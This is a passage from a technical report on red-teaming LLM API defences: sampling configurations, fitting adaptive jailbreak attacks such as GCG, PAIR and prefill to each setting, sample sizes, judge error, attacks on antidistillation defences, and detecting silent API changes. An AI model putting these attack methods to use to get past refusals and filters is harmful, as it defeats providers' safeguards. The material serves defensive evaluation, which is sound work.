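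In *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016) compared the algorithms on 135 known faults in 24 C programs, including Linux. One or two options were enough to trigger 83% of the faults. Pairwise and higher-strength covering arrays each found more than 92%, while enabling or disabling one option at a time found 78–80%. One fault involved seven options, although NIST (2016) wrote that no known failure had involved more than six.

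The arrays did worse in a second test that accounted for which options Linux allows together. The pairwise tool missed some valid pairs, and generating three-way arrays ran out of memory at 120 gigabytes. An API with eight components is far too small to have that problem.

### Why attacks may need more components

All of this evidence concerns accidental faults. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists the studies behind the rule, and in all but one, where researchers planted the errors, they had occurred naturally. A rare accidental fault does little harm because few users run into it, but an attacker looks for rare combinations on purpose and, once one works, can use it in every request.

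Providers also fix the simple failures first. If a provider tests components one at a time and fixes whatever breaks, the remaining failures are those that need two or more components together.

Layered defences make this worse. If a refusal, an input filter and an output filter can each block an attack alone, and getting past each takes a different component, the attack needs three components. A pairwise array isn't guaranteed to include a run with all three. A sensible minimum for t is therefore the number of layers an attacker has to get past, or more if one layer takes several components to defeat. This is only a rule of thumb, since one prefill might defeat two layers at once.

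Stöckle and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem. They had no data on how many security rules it takes to break a program, so they borrowed the limit of six from software testing and called it a strong assumption. Kuhn and colleagues add that covering arrays may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events. That could apply to attacks that build up over a long conversation, because a table with one setting per component doesn't record what happened in each turn.

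The evidence is thinner for language models. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) come fairly close to testing the assumption in *TESTIFAI*. They altered the inputs of five models, four for images and one for text. The text model, RoBERTa, classifies whether two questions mean the same thing, and its inputs were altered with synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation, each at five strengths. A separate model used the results for one or two kinds of alteration to predict accuracy when three or four were combined, and its error on aggregate robustness was below 7%.

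This is encouraging, but it concerns the average accuracy of classifiers on altered inputs. An average can be nearly right even when one combination is badly wrong, and an attacker needs only one such combination. Arif and colleagues also didn't vary API settings, so we can infer little about them from this result.

*SafetyRepro* did vary settings of this kind. Li and colleagues found that interactions between two factors accounted for 41–54% of the variation in scores from written answers. They didn't include larger interactions, so the result is a strong argument against relying on single changes but doesn't show whether testing pairs is enough. A direct test would run a full design, like the one that produced the 57,600 answers above, against a real defence and count how many components each failure depends on.

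### A staged plan for the example API

When a full design is too large to run, the tester can start with the configurations that matter most and add the others in stages. The counts below are for the version of the API without the ban on logit bias and logprobs.

| Stage | New runs |
|---|---|
| Deployed profile | 1 |
| Most permissive profile, with the filter on and off | 2 |
| One component at a time | 10 |
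| Pairwise array | 8 |
| Follow-up | up to 6 for each failing array run |

The deployed profile comes first because a failure there affects customers now. It also serves as the baseline for the sweep and as run 1 of the array, so the tester needs to test it only once.

The tester then does two runs in the most permissive profile, where the attacker may use any optional feature. There is one run for each filter setting, because customers can't choose that setting. If an attack succeeds, the log shows which features it used, which gives the tester a first idea of the cause. If none succeeds, the other stages are still necessary, because the test attacker may have used the features badly.

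The one-at-a-time runs then show which components can break the defence on their own, and the array covers the 43 pairs that those runs miss. Someone who can do only about ten runs across these two stages would do better to choose the array, which covers more pairs, although its failures take more work to trace. Every stage needs enough trials per configuration to tell a real change from chance. This matters most in follow-up runs, where one wrong result can lead the tester to investigate the wrong component.

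Before any follow-up, the plan takes 21 runs, compared with 576 to test every possible configuration. If all 21 pass, the tester has tried every pair of settings at least once. The API also has 628 combinations of three settings, of which the array's nine runs can include at most 504. Covering all 628 takes at least 18 runs, and would be the next step if the defence has three layers. Six-way coverage, the top of NIST's range, would take at least 144 runs, a quarter of the full design.

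## What each tested configuration needs: a fitted attacker and enough samples

Finding no failures in any of the 21 runs of that plan would mean little if the attack suited only the baseline configuration, or if each run had so few trials that it could miss a real failure.

### When a low score comes from the attack

If a sweep replays one fixed attack, its results can't separate how well the defence works in each configuration from how well the attack suits that configuration. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, give an example in which only the attack changed. They used GCG, which adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string step by step until the model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen phrase. Llama 2 starts every answer with an invisible space token. The attack succeeded on 91% of 100 requests when the chosen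 phrase included this token, and on 63% when it didn't.

Decoding settings can cause a similar error. A prompt tuned under greedy decoding may work less reliably when the model samples its answers. If a tester raises the temperature and replays the same prompts, attack success may fall, and the higher temperature will seem to protect the model, even though an attacker who expected sampling would have tuned the prompts for it.

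Each score is therefore only an upper bound on robustness, and the bound can be close to the true value in one configuration and far from it in another. Suppose the best possible attack succeeds 40% of the time in configuration A and 60% in B. An attack developed in A might succeed 38% of the time there and 15% in B. The sweep would then wrongly rank B as safer.

### How adaptive testing became standard

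Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem first. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient, the direction in which changes to the pixels raise the classifier's error fastest. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

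One of those defences resized and padded each image at random. Its developers tested an attack fitted to a small set of random patterns, and the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed fitting an attack to a larger set as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues did so and reduced accuracy to 0%.

An adaptive attack is one built after the defence is completely specified, by someone who knows how it works. If the defence changes, the attack has to account for the change. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still defeated all 13 of the defences they chose. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. A tester who uses the baseline's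 attack on every configuration in a sweep makes the same mistake. Libon and colleagues point out that defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have a similar history.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a program that assembles an attack for each defence from known techniques. On 10 of 24 defences, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than a standard fixed set of attacks, and it did about as well or better on the others. This suggests that Tramèr and colleagues were too pessimistic when they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A sweep of 21 configurations would be very laborious by hand, but a program of this kind could fit an attack to each one, as long as somebody has already thought of the techniques it needs.

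Some results show that the attack itself is flawed. Athalye and colleagues list several for image classifiers, such as an attack that can see inside the model doing worse than one that can't, or a success rate that doesn't rise when larger changes to the image are allowed. For an API, more queries or an extra optional feature shouldn't make an attack less successful. A provider can also run the attack in each configuration with the defence switched off. If the attack fails even then, its failure against the defence in that configuration isn't evidence that the defence works.

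### A student that weights its training data

Two 2026 studies of distillation left the interface alone and changed what the attacker does with the answers. Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the answers that help it most. For an answer y to a prompt x, they estimate the value as

v = −⟨∇L(θ), ∇log p(y | x; θ)⟩

where θ are the student's parameters and L is its loss on held-out problems. This is nearly the same calculation that antidistillation sampling makes for each token, with the sign reversed, so a high value means that training on the answer should lower the student's loss. The attacker can also use the real student instead of a proxy.

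Within each small batch, an answer's training weight is proportional to exp(s × v). Setting s to 0 gives ordinary training. The experiments used s = 0.5, so an answer with v = 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with v = −2. Answers full of repeated junk get little weight, so the attacker doesn't need a rule to recognise them.

Allouah and colleagues used the same teacher, proxy and student models as the original test of antidistillation sampling. They also tested their own defence, product of experts (PoE), which blends the teacher's token probabilities with those of a small proxy student. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

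| Problems and defence | Teacher | Student, ordinary training | Student, weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 |
| GSM8K, PoE | 82 | 39 | 49 |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 |
| MATH, PoE | 60 | 9 | 13 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points and the weighted student's by only 5. Weighting made no difference without a defence, so it undoes the defence's damage rather than improving training in general.

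The stronger attack also removed the apparent advantage of antidistillation sampling over PoE. The weighted student did slightly better against antidistillation sampling, but the difference of 2 points is about the size of its standard error, so the two defences may be equally strong. PoE slowed generation less on GSM8K, by a factor of 1.6 compared with 2.9 for antidistillation sampling.

Weighting worked better than a simple filter. Allouah and colleagues discarded answers that contained characters from an unexpected script or a token repeated more than eight times in a row. Ordinary training on the remaining answers raised the student's accuracy by 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling and 5.5 points against PoE. Weighted training on all the answers raised it by a further 15.7 and 12.7 points, respectively. The filter discarded whole answers, whereas Libon and colleagues deleted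 the repetition and kept the useful part of each answer.

Another of their tests shows how a badly chosen setting can hide an attack's effect. They replaced the defence's proxy with a smaller model and at first kept the same penalty strength. The teacher's accuracy fell to 21%, and both students scored about 1%, so weighting seemed useless. When they reduced the strength until the teacher was back at 82%, the student scored 40% with ordinary training and 52% with weighted training. Testers who change a component in a sweep may therefore need to retune the defence before comparing attacks.

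These figures are still upper bounds on robustness, because the attacker sent no extra queries and did not rewrite the answers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* tests attackers who rewrite the answers, including one that uses a 14-billion-parameter model. But that model received a generic instruction and no information about the styles the defence introduces. An adaptive attacker, as Athalye and colleagues define one, would know those styles.

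### Training that continues after distillation

Most tests of a distillation defence measure the student right after it trains on the teacher's answers. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a real competitor would then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes its correct solutions more likely. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher generated with antidistillation sampling at three strengths. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

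| Answers used for distillation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| No defence | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Defence lowers teacher's accuracy by 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Defence lowers teacher's accuracy by 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Defence lowers teacher's accuracy by 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |

The defence's effect disappeared at the two weaker strengths. But after reinforcement learning, the student trained on undefended answers was on average only 0.3 points ahead of a model not trained on the teacher's answers, so there was almost no gain for the defence to prevent. Minerva, one of the harder benchmarks, provides better evidence because distillation added 2.5 points there, and students trained on the weakly defended answers kept nearly all of that gain.

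In a second experiment, with a Llama student of 3 billion parameters, the defence worked. After reinforcement learning, the student scored 27.9% with undefended answers and 24.3% with no distillation. With the defence at the 10% and 30% strengths, it scored 22.3% and 21.4%, so an attacker would have done better without the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students had a worse teacher, but the defence had lowered the first teacher's accuracy by the same percentages. Their title says that defences "easily break", which fits the first experiment better than the second.

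The researchers have stronger evidence about summarised reasoning. They gave the summaries and final answers to a weak model, which wrote out full reasoning from them, and trained the Llama student on the result. This student did worse after distillation alone than one trained on the teacher's real reasoning, but after reinforcement learning the two were about equal on the two harder benchmarks. Reasoning that the weak model wrote without the summaries gave no benefit, so the useful information came from the summaries. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. However, a second round of training on the open models left a small gap in favour of the teacher's real reasoning.

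A tester who compared summaries with full reasoning and stopped after distillation would have concluded that the summaries gave protection, but later training removed it. All of these experiments used small student models and maths problems, so the size of the effect could differ for a competitor's large model.

### More configurations or stronger attacks

Fitting an attack to each configuration uses compute that could otherwise go to testing more configurations. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request, or about 538 million for 100 requests in 21 configurations. PAIR, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, needs at most 60 answers from the target per request, or 126,000 in total across the same requests and configurations.

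Beyer and colleagues found that GCG can reach high success rates in far fewer steps than its default. They recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate. Testers should compare configurations the same way. If a tester allows 60 attempts per request under one configuration and 20 under another, some of the difference in success will come from the extra attempts.

Suppose a tester has 42,000 calls for the 21 runs, which is 2,000 per run if split evenly. The tester could instead use a third of them, about 670 per run, for a first pass with several attacks that need few calls and work in different ways. The other 28,000 could then go to the configurations where an attack came closest to succeeding, and to those where the attack failed even with the defence switched off. In the second group, a low attack score is almost no evidence that the defence works, because the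 attack also fails without it.

A tester can also let the attack program choose the configuration. The program tries some settings, then makes more attempts near those where attacks get further. This resembles what a real attacker would do, and it uses few calls on settings that clearly don't help. But the program can abandon a vulnerable configuration too early, since an attack that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The results also give little information about how much each component matters, because most of the calls go to a few configurations. A sensible compromise is to give every configuration in the plan a minimum number of trials and let the program allocate the rest.

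### How many trials a comparison needs

Such tests are often too small to measure modest changes. Beyer and colleagues report that common sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts and that some studies used as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

To compare success rates p₁ and p₂ in two configurations, the approximate number of trials needed in each is

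n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the rates are equal, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 15% rate then takes about 680 trials per configuration. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 686.

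A sweep makes many comparisons, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten is tested at the 0.5% level. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% even if the comparisons aren't independent, as when they share a baseline. The stricter level raises z₁ to 2.81 and the number of trials to about 1,160.

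| Attack success at the baseline and after the change | Trials per configuration, one comparison | Trials per configuration, ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | 6,510 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 1,160 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 330 |
| 10% and 30% | 60 | 100 |

For the 21-run plan, with 20 comparisons against the baseline, distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 15% takes about 1,300 trials per run, or 27,300 in total. Because every comparison uses the baseline, giving it about 4.5 times as many trials as each of the other runs can cut the total by more than a quarter.

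The trials have to be independent. Ten answers to each of 68 prompts make 680 answers, but a prompt that works once will probably work again. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, those 680 answers give about as much information as 124 independent ones. Adding prompts would help much more than collecting extra answers to each prompt.

Using the same prompts in both configurations can reduce the number needed. Suppose a change makes the attack newly succeed on 6% of all prompts and newly fail on 1%. The overall success rate still rises by 5 points, but the other 93% of prompts add no noise to the comparison. A test for paired results then needs about 220 prompts instead of 680.

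Results for a distillation defence also vary between training runs, and testing each student on more questions doesn't remove that variation. In Allouah and colleagues' MATH experiment, the student's accuracy against PoE was 3.9 points higher with weighting. Over three training runs, the standard error of that difference was about 3 points if the two sets of results were independent, so the gain could easily be chance.

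An attack with a 1% chance of success will fail in all of 300 independent trials about 5% of the time. So if a run of 300 trials has no successes, the upper limit on the attack's success rate is still about 1%, with 95% confidence. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times. If 21 such runs all have no successes, the tester has to raise the limit to about 2% to have 95% confidence that it holds for all of them at once.

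### Why the worst result looks worse than it is

A provider that wants to know the worst case will look at the configuration with the highest measured attack success rate. Suppose the true rate is 10% in all 20 configurations and each gets 100 trials. The standard error of each measured rate is 3 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 16% on average. The provider might then withdraw a feature because of sampling noise.

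Noise therefore makes the worst case look worse than it is. Weak attacks and untested configurations have the opposite effect, but these errors won't reliably cancel because their sizes depend on different things.

A tester can correct for this noise by rerunning the worst configuration with fresh prompts and reporting only the new result. In the example, the new result would average 10%. Including the first 100 trials would bring back part of the error, because the tester picked that configuration for its high result in those trials. The next few configurations on the list are also worth rerunning, because the true worst may have had a low attack success rate by chance in the first run. Likewise, a tester who tries ten attacks in a configuration and keeps the best should measure its success on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

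Fresh trials also make a loose threshold reasonable in the first stage, because a false alarm leads to only one more run, while a missed failure may never be retested. The strict, corrected threshold matters more in the second stage, before the tester claims that a component weakens the defence.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

Suppose an attack succeeds in 10 of 100 trials at the baseline and 15 of 100 with a prefill. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the tester can't conclude that the prefill has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −4 to +14 points, so attack success could have more than doubled. With 100 trials per configuration, a test would miss a real rise from 10% to 15% about four times out of five.

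To show that a component makes little difference, the tester needs an equivalence test like the one Gringras used for wrappers. These tests need many trials when the margin is small. If the true rate is 10% in both configurations, the tester needs about 620 trials in each to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 5 points of each other. A margin of 2 points requires about 3,850 trials in each.

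### When the judge changes with the configuration

More trials don't correct a judge that makes mistakes. If the attack's true success rate is p, and the judge recognises a share s of the successes but also counts a share f of the failures as successes, the measured rate is

s × p + f × (1 − p)

With p = 5%, s = 90% and f = 2%, the measured rate is 6.4%. Suppose a prefill makes every answer begin with "Sure, here is", and the judge wrongly counts more refusals as harmful, so f rises to 10%. The measured rate becomes 14.0%, although the attack works no better. With 300 trials in each configuration, the difference would be highly statistically significant.

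Judges do vary this much. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judge models score 5,269,564 answers from 25 models under 10 attacks, including prefilling. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by as much as 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. One judge has a stricter definition of success, which would explain a constant gap but not one that depends on the attack. Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so the comparison can't show which judge was wrong.

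Beyer and colleagues do have human labels for a smaller case, a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's answers safe and 78.9% of Claude's. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. These figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart, but a small reading error wouldn't close the gap. Under human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance would produce 38% of the time, so the automated judge had been harsher on Claude than on o1.

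Repeated attempts make a false positive on any given request much more likely. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and an attack makes 60 attempts at each request, an attack that never works will still appear to succeed on about 45% of requests. A configuration that allows more attempts would then look weaker because of the judge's errors alone.

Other details of the set-up can matter too. In another experiment by Beyer and colleagues, GCG's success against Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the chat template, the filter for allowed tokens and the numerical precision. It fell to 47% without the system message. Each figure comes from only 100 requests, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. For example, the 8-point gap between two common templates isn't statistically significant if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

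Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than one judge and checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. In a sweep, the tester would want to do this in each configuration whose result matters, since a judge that works well at the baseline may fail after a change. An attack that succeeds in 5% of 680 trials produces 34 successes, few enough for one person to read in full. The tester also has to read a sample of the answers scored as failures, because a change in s can hide a real weakness, just as a change in f can create a false one.

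## Reporting the configuration and testing again when the API changes

Testers may report that a defence stops 95% of attacks. A provider can tell whether that figure holds for its own API only if the testers recorded enough about their configuration to compare it with the provider's, and if neither configuration has changed since.

### What a result depends on

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 272 studies of jailbreaks and the defences against them, in a collection they last updated in May 2026. They treat every result as a tuple

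⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩

of model, attack, defence, dataset and judge. Each letter stands for an item together with its settings, such as a filter and its threshold. Two results are directly comparable only when all five items and their relevant settings match.

They then tested 11 models, 20 attacks and nine defences on the same 100 harmful requests, and had three automated judges score every answer. Some attacks and defences need access to a model's internals, so they ran those only on the five models they could host themselves. That left 1,662 combinations and 166,200 answers.

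In this scheme, the model's entry is meant to cover how users reach the model, but a tester can easily write down only its name. Nearly everything about the interface also stayed fixed in these experiments. The models ran at temperature 0, wrote at most 512 tokens and answered a single turn, so the 166,200 answers don't show a provider how a defence would perform on a model served at temperature 1. The interface profile and the two budgets in Libon and colleagues' framework should therefore have their own entries.

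Reporting an attack's name isn't enough either, because the result can depend on which model writes the attack prompts. With ABJAttack, one of the 20 attacks, 27% of requests succeeded against Qwen3-8B when Qwen3-8B also wrote the prompts, and 61% succeeded when Vicuna-13B wrote them. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a far more capable model than Vicuna, wrote them, only 42% succeeded, partly because GPT-5.2 refused to write the prompt 14% of the time, while Vicuna never refused.

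A reader also needs the success rate with no attack. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but, on average, to only 24.8% of the versions rewritten by attacks. Hong and colleagues found cases where a model answered the plain request but couldn't understand the version in code or reversed text. Someone who saw only the 24.8% might think the model had resisted attacks that it had failed to understand.

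The record should also include how much the defence degrades service for honest users. On the six models reached through an API, a simple output filter cut average attack success from 26.5% to 2.7%. It also lowered accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points, so few providers would want to run it.

### The same answers under different judges

Hong and colleagues saved the answers from the ABJAttack experiment and scored them again without sending new requests. One of their judges, the HarmBench classifier, reads an answer together with a description of the harmful behaviour to look for. They gave it the attacker's full prompt as the description in one run and the original harmful request in another. A third set of scores came from a GPT-4.1 mini judge that saw only the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers marked as harmful in each case.

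| Model that wrote the attack prompts | HarmBench, given the attack prompt | HarmBench, given the original request | Judge that saw only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8 | 6.2 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 3.0 | 27.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0 | 18.0 | 61.0 |

Changing one input to the same classifier moved the measured success rate by 71 to 87 points and changed which version of the attack looked strongest. Hong and colleagues suggest that the classifier may count harmful text in the attack prompt against the answer when it is given that prompt, and may miss answers to the rewritten request when it is given the original one. They had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which input gives the most accurate rate. A report that says only "we used the HarmBench judge" leaves out the judge's input, which readers need to interpret the success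 rate.

The choice of judge can determine whether a defence appears to help. The RPO defence adds a tuned safety instruction to the prompt. With RPO, attack success rose by 3.2 points when scored by the answer-only judge but fell by 2.0 points when scored by a check for standard refusal phrases. HarmBench showed no clear effect.

Testers who save all of a model's answers can rescore them later with a better judge. If the model is hosted, this may be the only way to correct a result, because the provider may retire the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and retired it exactly a year later. Requests to it now return an error, although researchers can apply for continued access.

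### An example report

The table below reports a test of an invented filter, LyricLock, on an invented model, Heron-2.

| Entry | What the testers write |
|---|---|
| Defence | LyricLock 1.2, an output filter that blocks answers containing song lyrics |
| Model and date | Heron-2, version of 15 October 2026; tested 3–7 November 2026 from a new account |
| Components varied (baseline first) | Prefill: off, on. System prompt: provider's, attacker's. Temperature: 1, 2. Answer limit: 4,096 tokens, 40 tokens |
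| Components fixed | One turn per conversation; reasoning summarised; no logprobs or logit bias on this API |
| Configurations run | 10 of 16: the baseline, each single change, each set of three changes, all four changes |
| Budgets per configuration | D = 300 prompts, Q = 6,000 calls (up to 20 attempts per prompt) |
| Attacker | Knows how the filter works; a second model, named with its version, rewrites failed prompts; tuned separately in each configuration |
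| Test set | One request for each of 600 songs, with 300 kept back for reruns |
| Judge | A program looks for 20 consecutive words of the song; a person read 100 answers and disagreed on one |
| Result at the baseline | 6 of 300 songs (2%, 95% interval 1–4%) |
| Worst result, on fresh prompts | 27 of 300 songs (9%, 95% interval 6–13%) with prefill, the attacker's system prompt and the 40-token limit |
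| Same configuration, filter off | 213 of 300 songs (71%) |
| Cost to honest users | The filter blocked 8 of 400 harmless requests (2%) |
| Not tested | The six configurations with exactly two changes; longer conversations; more than 20 attempts; translated lyrics |

A claim limited to what these tests showed would be: "In November 2026, we tested Heron-2 with LyricLock on in ten single-turn configurations. In the worst one, an attacker with up to 20 attempts per song got 20 consecutive words of lyrics for about 9% of songs."

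"LyricLock stops 98% of attempts to extract lyrics" would be a poor summary, because it's true only of the baseline but sounds as if it applies to every configuration. The ten runs include every pair of settings, but one of the six untested configurations could still be worse than 9%. For example, the attacker's system prompt might have interfered with an attack that needs only the prefill and the short limit.

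### How one API changed in two years

Libon and colleagues point out that a threat model describes one provider's API at one point in time, and Anthropic's API has changed quickly. Anthropic once told customers, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve Claude's performance". It extended prefill to requests that use tools in January 2025, then began to withdraw prefill thirteen months later, starting with Claude Opus 4.6. The "First" experiment therefore remains relevant to a defence on DeepSeek's API, which still accepts a prefill, but not to one on a current Claude model.

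The table lists other changes from Anthropic's release notes that could affect a test.

| Date | Change | Consequence for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Default top-p falls from 0.999 to 0.99 on all models | Requests that leave out top-p now sample differently |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning, with the full text encrypted | A student model has less to train on |
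| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 accepts system messages in the middle of a conversation | An attacker gains an input channel |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 leaves out reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary | Two testers may receive different outputs |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 rejects non-default temperature, top-p and top-k | Old runs at other settings no longer apply |
| 28 October 2026 | Largest request grows from 32 to 128 MB | Attacks that need very long inputs have more room |
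| 3 November 2026 | Notes list Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 as carrying the text watermark | Word choice on existing models may work differently |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 checks every account for edited history before a reasoning block | An older account no longer avoids the check |

Some of these changes removed features that an attacker could use, and others added new ones. A provider therefore can't rely on an old test just because APIs have generally become stricter.

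Changes to defaults are easy to miss because the tester's code keeps working. The old top-p default discarded roughly the least likely 0.1% of the distribution at each step, and the new one discards roughly the least likely 1%. If a forgotten answer began with a token that only the old default kept, an unlearned model could have leaked it in April 2025 but not in June, with the same code and model name. Requests that don't set the effort parameter, which controls how much the model reasons, ran at "high" on Claude Opus 5 and run at "medium" on Opus 5.5. Testers should therefore write down the value of every parameter, since the defaults may have changed by the time anyone reads the result.

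An API may also process a request with settings other than those specified. After Anthropic removed a faster serving mode from Opus 4.6, requests for it ran at normal speed and returned no error. Only a field in the response showed the speed used. Another optional setting sends a refused request to a second model. A tester who leaves it on could score the second model's answer as if the first had written it. The log should include such response fields as well as the request.

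The watermark could affect tests that send the same prompt many times. Anthropic explains that the watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding words, instead of an ordinary random number, to choose the next word. If nothing else varied between requests, repeating a prompt would tend to repeat the answer, and 64 calls would give far fewer than 64 independent tries. A tester can check this by counting the distinct answers.

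### Detecting changes that nobody announces

Three kinds of test can reveal from outside that a provider has moved a model to other hardware, compressed its weights or edited a hidden system prompt while keeping its name:

| Method | What it needs | Requests per check | What it caught | What it missed or caught late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | An API that returns logprobs | 20, half before and half after | A single step of fine-tuning | Many small updates made with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning |
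| Rank-based uniformity test | A trusted local copy of the model | 100 | Hidden jailbreak prompts, other models, some 4-bit compression | 8-bit compression, for the most part |
| Endpoint fingerprints | Text output only | 800 per fingerprint | New models, new serving software, 8-bit compression | A temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 fingerprints |

Logprob tracking repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The logprobs vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages each token's logprob over ten requests on each of two dates and compares the averages. It then shuffles the 20 results between the dates many times to see how often chance would produce so large a gap. Chauvin and colleagues tested their method by applying 58 kinds and sizes of change to each of five open models. It scored 0.92 at telling changed models from originals, on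 a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Repeating a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.88 and cost more than 2,000 times as much.

They also checked 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, and 34 of the 37 were on open-weight models. Of the four providers whose reactions they describe, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. Nobody confirmed the 37, so the true number could be smaller, but it could also be larger because the threshold for an alarm was deliberately high. The rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long sweep would have about a 7% chance of a suspected change partway through, which is another reason to rerun the baseline at the end.

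If an API doesn't return logprobs, a tester can still detect changes to the model by using prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely output. At a low temperature, even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one token starts to appear nearly every time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that finds such prompts by trial and monitors the responses to them. In tests on 131 commercial endpoints and on controlled benchmarks, the method was about as accurate as methods that use more than the output text, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the best text-only alternatives. However, the tester has to find separate prompts for each endpoint, and perhaps new ones after each change. The method probably works less well for customers using models such as Sonnet 5 that don't allow a low temperature.

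*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare an API with a copy of the model that the tester runs locally. The tester sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the API once and to the local copy 100 times. For each prompt, the tester scores all the answers by how unlikely their words are under the local model, and notes where the API's answer ranks. The 100 ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest if the two models are the same, and tend to bunch together if the API serves something else.

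Their measure of sensitivity is the chance of detection, averaged over every share of requests that the provider might send to the altered model. Hidden jailbreak prompts scored 0.86 to 0.90, and 4-bit compression scored 0.39 to 0.64. With 8-bit compression, two of the three models scored 0.05, which is the same as the test's false alarm rate, so the test did not detect the change. The method also requires the model's weights, so people outside the companies that make Claude and GPT models can't use it on them.

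Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use only the text an endpoint returns. They send each prompt in a fixed set many times, turn the first token of every answer into a list of numbers, and measure how far the results have moved from an earlier fingerprint. Evidence accumulates from one fingerprint to the next, so a small change can eventually trigger an alarm. In their controlled tests, the system caught every change at the next fingerprint except the small drop in temperature, and raised no false alarms. It caught a switch to 8-bit weights at once, perhaps because it sends eight times as many requests as the rank test, though the two methods were also tested on different models.

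An alarm doesn't mean a defence has become weaker. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to different hardware after a machine failed. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of one model at another provider, DeepInfra, set off an alarm. Repeating a whole sweep after every alarm would be impractical when alarms are that frequent.

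The opposite error, missing a real change, is more worrying for a defence. All of these methods check the beginnings of answers to harmless prompts. If a provider loosened an output filter for dangerous chemistry, the reply to "x" would stay the same. The methods also don't detect when an API starts to accept a prefill or return more logprobs. A tester can cheaply check for such interface changes by sending one request per component each day (a prefill, a temperature of 2, a request for 20 logprobs) and recording whether the API accepts, ignores or rejects it. Anthropic also publishes some of each model's capabilities in machine-readable form, which a program can compare from day to day. To detect a changed filter, the tester has to keep resending a small set of attack prompts, including some that the filter normally blocks and some that it lets through.

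### Which tests to repeat

How much of the original plan to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | What to run again |
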